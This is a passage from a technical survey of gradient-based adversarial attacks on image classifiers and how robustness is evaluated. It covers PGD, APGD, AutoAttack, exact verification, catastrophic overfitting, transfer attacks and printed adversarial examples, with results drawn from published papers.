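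In the MNIST table, using 20 starts instead of one lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%. This is consistent with the conjecture that every start leads to about the same loss, because a small change in loss can change the network's answer. If an image's final loss is near the point where the answer changes, only some runs will fool the network, so extra starts can lower robust accuracy even when all the runs reach similar losses.

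### Comparing PGD with exact answers

For small networks, one can calculate the true robust accuracy and see what PGD missed. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) does this for several MNIST classifiers. A mixed-integer program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The max-norm box and most layers of a typical network are already linear constraints. ReLU units are harder to express this way because each one switches between two linear rules.

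Suppose that, within the box, a unit's input v stays between −1 and 3. Its output is u = max(v, 0). Tjeng and colleagues introduce a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and write

u ≥ v, u ≥ 0, u ≤ 3a, u ≤ v + (1 − a)

When a = 0, these constraints force u to be 0 and v to be at most 0. When a = 1, they force u to equal v and v to be at least 0. The solver then searches the box for a point that gives another class a higher score than the true one. It either finds such a point, which is an adversarial example, or proves that none exists.

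Each switch can double the number of cases to examine, so the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of switches. The method is practical because the inputs of many units keep the same sign throughout the box, so those units need no switch. In one network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of 121 per image needed a switch at a budget of 0.1. The solver took about 3.5 seconds per image, or roughly ten hours for the whole test set on eight processors.

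Tjeng and colleagues obtained exact results for four networks of this design, each trained for a different budget. The table shows accuracies converted from their reported error rates. The last column covers only images that the network classified correctly when clean but for which an adversarial example exists in the box.

| Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Vulnerable images that PGD found |
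|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 57% |

For networks trained without PGD, by minimising a proved upper bound on the loss, PGD overstates robust accuracy by only 0.27 points at a budget of 0.1 but by 9.76 points at 0.4. At the larger budget, it misses more than two in five of the vulnerable images. A small network trained on PGD examples had 90.97% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.1, which is 0.71 points above its true robust accuracy of 90.26%.

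The images PGD missed were mostly those whose nearest adversarial example was almost as far away as the budget allowed. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that such images have fewer adversarial examples in the box, so fewer starting points lead to one. This analysis used one random start per image, and restarts would probably have found some of the missing examples. They also point out that someone could make a network look robust under PGD when it isn't, by training it so that as many of its adversarial examples as possible lie just inside the budget.

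These results show that PGD can fall well short of the worst case, but they don't refute the conjecture about first-order attacks. The solver searches the whole box without following a gradient, so it may find points that no gradient-based attack could be expected to reach. A fairer test of the conjecture needs a better gradient-based attack.

### Why fixed steps fail

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) built an attack by changing two parts of PGD, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. They call the version with an automatic step size Auto-PGD, or APGD.

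APGD uses the same sign step and projection as PGD, and adds momentum by combining three quarters of the new move with one quarter of the previous one. The first steps have size 2ε, large enough to cross the whole box. In a run of 100 iterations, APGD checks its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 of them. It halves the step size at a check if either of these is true:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
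- The highest loss found so far hasn't improved since the last check, and APGD didn't halve the step size there.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point found so far. It takes large steps through the box early on, then searches more finely around the best point.

The two-input loss from the previous section, L(δ) = δ₁ + 0.4δ₂ − 2δ₁δ₂ with a budget of 1, shows how this helps. BIM with a step size of 1 alternated between (0, 0) and (1, 1) and never improved. Without momentum, APGD starts from the clean input with steps of 2 and jumps between (1, 1) and (−1, −1). At most half of those steps raise L, so at the first check APGD halves the step size to 1 and returns to (0, 0), the best point so far. It then alternates as BIM did until the second check halves the step size to 0.5. It then moves through (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0) and (1, −0.5) to (1, −1), the best corner.

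The best fixed step size depends on the network, so the attacker has to guess it. Croce and Hein ran PGD with 100 steps from each of five starts. On the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues released, accuracy was 44.93% with a step size of ε/10 and 46.46% with 2ε, so the smaller steps made the attack stronger. On a network trained with feature scattering, accuracy was 67.38% with ε/10 and 57.31% with 2ε. A researcher who tried only the smaller size would have overstated that network's robustness by at least ten points.

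APGD lowered accuracy further than the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 networks. One exception was feature scattering, where APGD left accuracy at 62.03%. Croce and Hein suspect that the gradients of such networks are misleading, and that very large steps do better because they act as a partly informed random search.

They also found that the loss under fixed-step PGD usually levels off after a few iterations, at a lower value than APGD reaches. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that an attack has found the worst case. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) relied partly on such a plateau to judge that 20 steps of PGD were enough for small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Two of the networks, trained with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, had similar average final losses under attack (0.388 and 0.440). But their robust accuracies at a budget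 of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%.

Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reliably distinguish robust networks from weaker ones. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two networks also had similar accuracies (72.98% and 75.26%). The experiment does show that robustness at one budget can be a bad guide to robustness at another. It used only one dataset, one network design and three random starts. It also used no attack stronger than PGD, so a stronger attack might lower the 68.24% figure too.

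### Why the cross-entropy loss fails

The loss turned out to matter more than the step size. Write z₁, z₂ and so on for the logits and pᵢ for the probability of class i. The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. If the network is almost certain of the true class, p_y is near 1 and every other pᵢ is near 0, so the whole gradient is tiny. That alone wouldn't trouble a sign attack, which ignores the gradient's size. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and a small enough value becomes exactly 0, which leaves the attack with no direction to move in.

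Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number can make the gradient vanish without changing any of the network's answers. With logits of 5, 3 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.876. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives 500, 300 and 0, and the second class then has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to 0, so the gradient becomes 0 too.

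Croce and Hein tested PGD on a CIFAR-10 network whose training controls its level sets, the surfaces on which its output is constant. Almost every entry of the input gradient was 0, and PGD was ineffective. The same attack worked much better after they divided the logits by a constant, which did not change the network's decisions.

Their replacement, the difference of logits ratio or DLR loss, avoids probabilities altogether:

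DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

The numerator is the true class's lead over its closest rival, and the minus sign in front makes DLR positive only when the network is wrong. The denominator cancels any rescaling of the logits. If the true class has the largest logit, the logits 5, 3 and 0 give −(5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = −0.4, and the logits 500, 300 and 0 also give −0.4. The loss from Carlini and Wagner that Mądry and colleagues tried uses only the numerator, with the same minus sign, so extreme scaling can still affect it.

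The DLR loss also has a targeted version, which pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class. Croce and Hein run it against the nine wrong classes that score highest on the clean image. On the feature scattering network, APGD left 48.96% accuracy with the untargeted DLR loss and five starts, and 37.29% with the targeted loss. A single run that always pushes towards the highest-scoring wrong class may miss another class that is easier to reach.

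In untargeted attacks on the 43 networks, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.47% with the DLR loss. APGD left 54.00% and 48.53%. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR therefore lowered average accuracy by 4 to 5 points, while switching from fixed steps to APGD lowered it by 1 to 2.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to choose:

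- APGD with the cross-entropy loss
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail on it. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 networks without random components, all taken from published defence papers. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. For the remaining network, the original paper reported an accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's, but its evaluation used 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

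Six CIFAR-10 networks, with budgets of about 8/255, show how differently the attacks can perform:

| Defence | Original paper | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
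| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Neural level sets | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The first row is the network from Mądry and colleagues, which lost only 3 points. Several later defences had seemed much more robust than this network but turned out to be less robust. Feature scattering, for example, had appeared to be more than 13 points ahead but was more than 7 points behind.

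On the second, third and fourth networks in the table, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy above the published figure, while the DLR attack cut it by 23 to 37 points. The last network keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes its output jump as the input changes. Gradients are unreliable across such jumps, and Square Attack was the most effective attack on this network.

The universal-adversary conjecture holds up well on the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained. The best fixed-step PGD that Croce and Hein tried left the network with 44.81% accuracy, and AutoAttack lowered that by less than a percentage point. The defences that broke don't strictly refute the conjecture as worded either. The DLR attack maximises a different loss, so its success doesn't prove that PGD missed higher maxima of the cross-entropy loss.

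A network that survives PGD is not necessarily safe from other gradient-based attacks, although people drew that lesson from the conjecture. The lesson may be roughly right for networks trained on PGD examples, where the original evidence came from. On other networks, PGD may fail more because of the loss or the step size than because the network is robust.

An attack that uses no gradients is sometimes stronger than the best gradient-based attack. On the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, both versions of APGD left 90.57% accuracy in their AutoAttack settings. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 88.56%, and AutoAttack's four attacks together left 88.50%.

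### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is now the usual test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, a defence paper from 2026, describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. The paper also reports that one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy falls as the attacks get stronger, from 86.10% on clean images to 62.29% under FGSM, 53.92% under 20-step PGD, 51.75% under 100-step PGD and 49.10% under AutoAttack. Accuracy is 50.38% if an image counts only when the network classifies it correctly under FGSM, both PGD attacks and an attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss. This is lower than under any of those attacks alone, so they must succeed on partly different images.

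The gap between PGD and AutoAttack can be much larger. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained a network with a fast one-step method and measured 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack, so PGD alone overstated the network's robust accuracy by nearly nine points.

In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, whose training used 300 million synthetic images, had 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The attacks therefore defeat it on about a fifth of the test images it would otherwise get right. The network from Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy on the same list, so the best figure has risen by almost 30 points. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports AutoAttack accuracies from 26% to 64% among robust networks at the smaller budget of 4/255.

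AutoAttack's figures are upper bounds too, and RobustBench records a lower one when somebody finds a stronger attack:

| Network | AutoAttack | Best known attack | What lowered the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with a substitute gradient |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | adding a transfer attack |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | APGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack |

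MeanSparse takes a trained network and adds an operation that removes small variations in its activations. It would lead the table by its AutoAttack score, but the stronger attack used an approximate gradient for the added operation and brought the score below 73.71%, so MeanSparse is second. The neural ODE network builds on another robust network, and attackers lowered its score by 7 points using adversarial examples made on that other network. Both attacks rely on knowledge of how the particular defence works, which a standard test with fixed settings can't take into account. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences.

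Researchers also change the test to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, which it found much less effective on its networks, and uses a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images. Its accuracies come out about half a point higher than the leaderboard's, a small difference but enough to change the order of closely ranked networks. Faulty code can also make attacks look weaker. *AttackBench* (2024), which compares gradient-based attacks under the same limit on the number of calls to the network, found implementation problems that kept many of the attacks from finding better solutions or running at all.

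An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a proof can give a lower bound. One small network on RobustBench has 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and a proved robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, so the true value is known to within 0.4 points. Croce and Hein report a similar case on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, with 93.96% under AutoAttack and a proved minimum of 93.32%. The original paper had reported 96.38% under its own attack, which was at least 2.4 points too high.

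Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. The small CIFAR-10 network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, less than half the leader's figure. Exact verification also still has the scaling problem that Tjeng and colleagues encountered. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) speeds up verification by checking several images together, but it builds on their encoding, whose running time grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs that can switch. RobustBench lists no proved minimum for the leading CIFAR-10 network, and it remains unknown how close the network's true robust accuracy is to the 73.71% upper bound.

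## Where one-step and many-step attacks behave differently

Against a fixed network, extra steps usually help the attacker, and BIM and PGD find errors that FGSM misses. But in adversarial training the network changes in response to the attack, and a network trained on FGSM examples can have no robustness to PGD. FGSM can also do better than BIM when the attacker has to fool an unfamiliar network, or when the adversarial image is printed and photographed before it reaches the network.

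### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained the image classifier Inception v3 on ImageNet, replacing half of each batch with adversarial examples. The network trained on FGSM examples was more accurate on test images attacked with FGSM than on clean ones. It classified 76.6% of the clean images correctly, and 87.0% when FGSM changed each pixel value by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale.

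FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, and this can leave a trace of the label in the image. For example, a classifier with two classes, A and B, might use a score f(x) that is positive for A. To raise the loss, FGSM lowers f on images of A by adding −ε sign(∇f) and raises f on images of B by adding +ε sign(∇f). If sign(∇f) is roughly the same pattern on every image, each attacked image contains that pattern with a sign that reveals its class. A network that learns to detect the pattern can then classify the image without using any features of the object.

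Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it. They also found the effect in the older MNIST network from Goodfellow and colleagues, where nobody had noticed it because only 79 labels leaked in 10,000 test images, far fewer than the ordinary errors.

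The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. A network trained and tested on single-step attacks towards the least likely class classified 77.3% of clean images and 72.0% of attacked images correctly. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against testing robustness with FGSM and the true label, and suggest using the network's own predicted label instead.

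Stopping the leak did not make the network robust, though. Training on least-likely-class steps raised accuracy against that one-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9% at a budget of 16. Against BIM, the trained network scored 23.2%, slightly worse than the 25.9% of a network without adversarial training. The permitted changes and the attacker's knowledge were the same in both tests, so the difference comes entirely from how each attack searches for a perturbation.

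### Gradient masking

How can a network resist one step so well and twenty steps so badly? Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that training on FGSM examples has two very different solutions. The network can have a low loss everywhere in S(x), which is real robustness. Or it can have a low loss at the one point that FGSM picks and a high loss elsewhere:

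J(x + δ_FGSM, y) ≪ max J(x + δ, y) over all δ in S(x)

The weights determine the gradient, and the gradient determines which point FGSM picks. Training on FGSM examples can therefore lower the loss either by making the network more robust or by changing the gradient so that FGSM picks a harmless corner of the allowed region. The training loss looks equally good in both cases. The second case is an instance of gradient masking, where a network's gradients mislead or stall an attack although adversarial examples exist.

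Tramèr and colleagues tested the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained on least-likely-class steps. On an ordinary Inception v3, a single least-likely-class step reached on average 19% of the loss reached by an iterative attack. On the adversarially trained network, it reached 7%. The trained network's loss curved sharply close to the clean image. It had not simply become flat, since its gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10).

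The error rates below are for 10,000 test images and a budget of 16/256. All four attacks aim for the least likely class.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Trained on one-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| One step, using the network's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, using the gradient of Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random half-step, then a gradient half-step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient half-steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

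Attacks on the ordinary network work much better with its own gradient than with one from Inception v4, but the Inception v4 gradient does more damage to the adversarially trained network. This should make any defender suspicious, because an attacker who knows the network's weights could also use the Inception v4 gradient. The last two rows show that replacing the first gradient step with a random one made the attack on the adversarially trained network stronger, so the gradient at the clean image gave a worse first step than a random direction did.

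To stop the network from influencing its own training examples, Tramèr and colleagues generated some of them on other, fixed networks. The worst error rate over a set of attacks generated on networks not used in training fell from 40.8% to 33.4% for Inception v3, and from 34.5% to 27.0% for a larger network. White-box iterative attacks still worked about as well as before.

### Catastrophic overfitting

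Networks trained on FGSM often start out robust, but then their accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to about 0%, even though they still resist the FGSM attack used in training. *Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this catastrophic overfitting.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded the collapse in a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. It came around epoch 23, where an epoch is one pass through the training data:

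| Measurement | Before the collapse | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the input gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point in the box. It equals 1 if the loss is linear in the box. Until the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so a single step was nearly as effective as many. Afterwards, the gradient at the clean image gave almost no information about the rest of the box.

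Over five runs, FGSM training ended with 0.00% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for training on 10-step PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced this collapse in a shallow network with one convolutional layer and four filters, the small grids of weights that the layer slides across the image. One filter had turned into an edge detector that amplified tiny amounts of noise. When they set that filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71.

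Collapse during training seems to depend on whether the loss stays close to linear over the distance a single step covers, not just on whether the attack takes one step or many. Training on two-step PGD also collapsed, though at larger budgets than FGSM training did. On ImageNet, FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255.

All these measurements use the same threat model. After the collapse, the box still contains an adversarial example for practically every image, and PGD finds it while FGSM doesn't. The collapse therefore reflects a severe difference in how well the two attacks search the box, so nobody should replace PGD with FGSM in training without checking the result.

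### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues found that a small change to FGSM training could prevent the collapse. They started from a random point in the box, took one sign step and clipped the result. Their CIFAR-10 networks had a budget of 8/255, and they tested them with 50-step PGD and ten restarts:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
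| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The network with 46.06% robust accuracy took about 12 minutes to train, and the one with 50.69% took 69. To show that the robustness was real, Wong and colleagues also trained small MNIST networks and computed their exact robust accuracy with the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues. At a budget of 0.1, the network trained with the random-start method had a robust accuracy of 96.8%, and one trained on PGD had 96.7%.

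One proposed explanation for why a random start helps FGSM training is that it makes the examples more varied. Away from the ends of the brightness scale, plain FGSM changes each value by only −ε, 0 or +ε, whereas a random start produces examples throughout the box of allowed perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training on PGD examples after moving every perturbation to a corner of the box. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so training evidently does not need examples from inside the box.

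They argue instead that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter. Some values start on the far side of zero and never reach the limit. If the step is a times the budget, with a between 0 and 2, the root-mean-square change to a value is

ε √(1/3 + a²/2 − a³/6)

For a = 1.25, the setting that did best, the root-mean-square change per pixel is 0.89ε, or about 7 levels out of a budget of 8. For a = 2, the random-start setting that collapsed, it is exactly ε, because a step of 2ε takes any starting value to its limit. The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's L2 length, so a shorter step keeps FGSM where that approximation is still reasonably accurate.

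If the perturbation's length is what matters, a random start should be unnecessary. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with plain FGSM and a step of 7/255, and got 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% with a random start and 36.35% with the full step of 8/255. They stopped training early in all three cases, which is why the last figure isn't zero. These results strongly support the length explanation for a budget of 8/255.

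However, shorter steps can't fully explain why a random start helps, at least when the noise is strong. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (Gui, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a later method, N-FGSM, which counters the collapse with stronger starting noise and no clipping, both of which make the perturbations larger.

With the recommended step of 1.25ε, the random start raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed adding a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. This prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone.

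### Newer explanations and remedies

Several later explanations of the collapse return to the idea behind label leaking. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* treated the leak mainly as a problem for testing, but the leaked label information could also cause the collapse. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) argues that the label information in the perturbation eventually dominates the network's predictions. Gui and colleagues observed what they call label flipping: after the collapse, when the network misclassified a training image, adding the FGSM perturbation usually made it predict the correct class. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025) adds that, after the collapse, label information from some images can carry over to others.

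*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that a network has learned to associate with a class. A CIFAR-10 network trained on random-start FGSM with a budget of 16/255 collapsed to 0.00% accuracy under PGD while scoring 76.62% under FGSM. A second network, trained with an extra term that pushed each image's sign pattern away from the running average for its class, did not collapse and ended with 33.99% under 10-step PGD and 44.15% under FGSM. Because interfering with the class patterns prevented the collapse, this supports the comparison better than a resemblance alone would. Retraining a collapsed network on clean images helped only temporarily, but penalising weights far from their layer's average kept training stable.

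Another explanation concerns the weights themselves. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights every 100 batches, together with their running average. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss never changed by more than 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69–77%, so the loss provided almost no signal for undoing the damage.

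To prevent collapse, Pan checks accuracy under PGD on held-out images after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average when accuracy drops too far. The reset prevented every collapse in a one-step method that otherwise collapsed in half its CIFAR-10 runs. But it fails for plain FGSM training, the method Pan used for the measurements above, because there the average eventually drifts too. The measurements describe the collapse convincingly, but they don't explain why the weights start to drift in that direction. Pan's account and the label-based ones could both be right, since Pan's concerns the path of the weights and the others concern what the network has learned.

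A few PGD steps may also not be enough to detect the problem. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% after the collapse, although ten-step PGD broke the network.

Many remedies change how the attack starts or how far it steps, as *SORA* (2026) describes in a survey of earlier work. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, keep the one-step attack and change the loss. Write z for the logits of the clean image, Δz for the change that the attack causes in them, and ∇J for the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. The loss on the attacked image is then at most

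J(clean) + Δz·∇J + ¼‖Δz‖²

This upper bound is You and Lee's training objective. Its last term penalises any large change in the logits, even one that favours the right class, so the model no longer benefits without penalty when an attack reveals the label. They report better robustness and a smoother loss.

### How good one-step training has become

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty training methods with the same network design, data and schedule. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs:

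| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 1,996 s |
| Random-start FGSM | 43.09% | 1,902 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 1,941 s |
| Label information elimination | 49.99% | 2,605 s |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 7,027 s |

The best one-step methods score within half a percentage point of PGD training and take well under half the time. Pan's method reached 50.45% with the weight reset. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, label information elimination and PGD training performed practically the same, at 19.88% and 19.77%.

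The figure for plain FGSM looks far too high for a method that collapses because Pan and Yao saved the version of each network that did best under 10-step PGD on held-out images, and these versions mostly came from before the collapse. Even so, random-start FGSM had a standard deviation of 5.33 points between runs. Another one-step method, ELLE, averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, which would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%. One-step training can now match PGD training, but its users still need many-step attacks to check whether it worked.

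### Transfer to other networks

Transfer attacks have a different threat model, in which the attacker knows the weights of the network used to make the examples (the source) but not those of the target. The box of permitted changes is the same, but raising the source's loss may not raise the target's.

Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer between four ImageNet networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, a third copy with a different activation function, and Inception v4. They attacked 1,000 images with a budget of 16. The last two columns below are averages over the twelve pairs of different networks.

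| Attack | Error rate on the source | Transfer rate | Error rate on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70% | 54% | 51% |
| BIM | 73–79% | 39% | 46% |
| BIM towards the least likely class | 99–100% | 12% | 31% |

The transfer rate is calculated only over images that the source classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The error rates cover all images, including the roughly one in five that these networks misclassify even without an attack. By either measure, the attack that fooled the source most often fooled the target least often. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that many-step attacks fit the perturbation too closely to the source's particular weights.

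FGSM's lead over BIM depends on which images the attacker submits. If the attacker submits only those that fool the source network, FGSM would lead by 15 points. With every image submitted, the lead would be 5 points, and almost zero for some pairs of networks. The lead over all images is larger if an error means that the true class is missing from the network's top five answers, with 26% for FGSM and 17% for BIM.

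Tramèr and colleagues also found that FGSM was the strongest transferred attack they tried, ahead of BIM and PGD. Adding a random first step to FGSM made it much stronger as a white-box attack but weaker when transferred.

These results come from Inception and ResNet classifiers in 2016 and 2017, and they don't establish that FGSM transfers best between today's networks. The weaker transfer also seems to be a problem with plain BIM and PGD rather than with all many-step attacks. Cheng and colleagues made a many-step attack transfer much better by changing only how it used the gradient, and momentum attacks also aim to improve transfer.

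### Printing and photographing

In their other 2016 paper, *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin and colleagues studied an attacker who knew the weights of Inception v3 but could not control its input directly. The attacker had to feed it a printed picture through a phone camera.

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" first compared the attacks digitally, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved accuracy even with a budget of 2. Accuracy then stayed roughly level up to a budget of 32 and fell almost to zero by 128, where the noise makes the pictures unrecognisable to people as well. BIM was stronger than FGSM at budgets below 48, but larger budgets did not improve it. The least-likely-class version of BIM caused errors on most images even at fairly small budgets.

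The physical test used clean and attacked pictures that were printed on an office printer and photographed by hand under ordinary indoor lighting. Software then cropped out each picture using QR codes in the corners of the page. The attacks were not adapted to the camera.

The destruction rate is the share of successful digital attacks that were undone by photographing the image. An attack counted as successful if the network classified the clean image correctly and the attacked image wrongly, and as undone if the network classified the photographed attacked image correctly. Each experiment used 102 images, either drawn at random or preselected so that the digital attack succeeded and the network gave its wrong answer with at least 80% confidence.

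| Budget | FGSM, random images | BIM, random images | FGSM, preselected | BIM, preselected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 5.1% | 60.0% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 14.6% | 64.7% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 32.4% | 77.5% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 49.5% | 80.8% |

The samples are small. The results for random images count only those on which the digital attack worked, probably about fifty for each attack at a budget of 16. A gap like that between 46.7% and 52.4% could easily be chance, but the gap at a budget of 16 is too wide to be chance, and FGSM examples survived better in every row.

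At a budget of 16, photographing the adversarial images reversed the ranking of the attacks. On random images in digital form, the network got 36.3% right under FGSM and 28.4% under BIM, so BIM was stronger. In the photographs, it got 36.4% right under FGSM and 49.0% under BIM. The least-likely-class attack weakened even more, with accuracy rising from 1.0% to 60.0%.

Preselecting images on which the digital attack had worked with high confidence made FGSM examples more likely to survive printing and photographing, but BIM examples less likely. Kurakin and colleagues think that iterative attacks achieve high confidence through subtle adjustments across many pixels, which printing and photographing destroy. FGSM's cruder pattern, which changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget, is damaged less.

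Simulated distortions of 1,000 digital images gave the same ranking. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of FGSM and BIM examples, but blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of the examples from iterative methods. This suggests that the photographed examples that failed did so mainly because they lost fine detail. Kurakin and colleagues also showed printed adversarial examples to a phone app that ran a different network, and the app misclassified them. In this demonstration, the attack worked without direct access to the network or knowledge of its weights.

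BIM's poor results apply to an attacker who optimises the digital image and then prints it. Kurakin and colleagues expected attacks that model printing and photography during the search to succeed more often. A many-step attack could do this by computing each gradient on a blurred or noisy copy of the image.

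## Which other attacks belong to the family

Many attacks resemble FGSM, BIM and PGD. Some use almost the same formula, some search the same box, and some even have the same name. An attack counts as a member of the family here if it meets four conditions:

- Budget: no input value may change by more than an ε that the attacker fixes in advance.
- Aim: the attack tries to raise a loss for one given input as far as it can within that budget, or to lower the loss for a target class.
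- Sign step: every step moves along the sign of the input gradient at the current point.
- Clipping: after every step, any value outside its permitted interval goes back to the nearest end.

FGSM, BIM and PGD pass by construction, so the test is only informative about other attacks.

An attack can meet the clipping condition without a clipping step if it never leaves the budget or the valid range of input values. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) writes BIM with no clipping, and explains that PGD needs it because of its random start and unrestricted step size. BIM can omit clipping to the budget if its steps are small enough, since K steps of ε/K from the clean input can't exceed the budget.

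### Changing the loss or the target

The test allows any loss, so PGD with the DLR loss and BIM aimed at the least likely class both pass. FGSM from a random start also passes.

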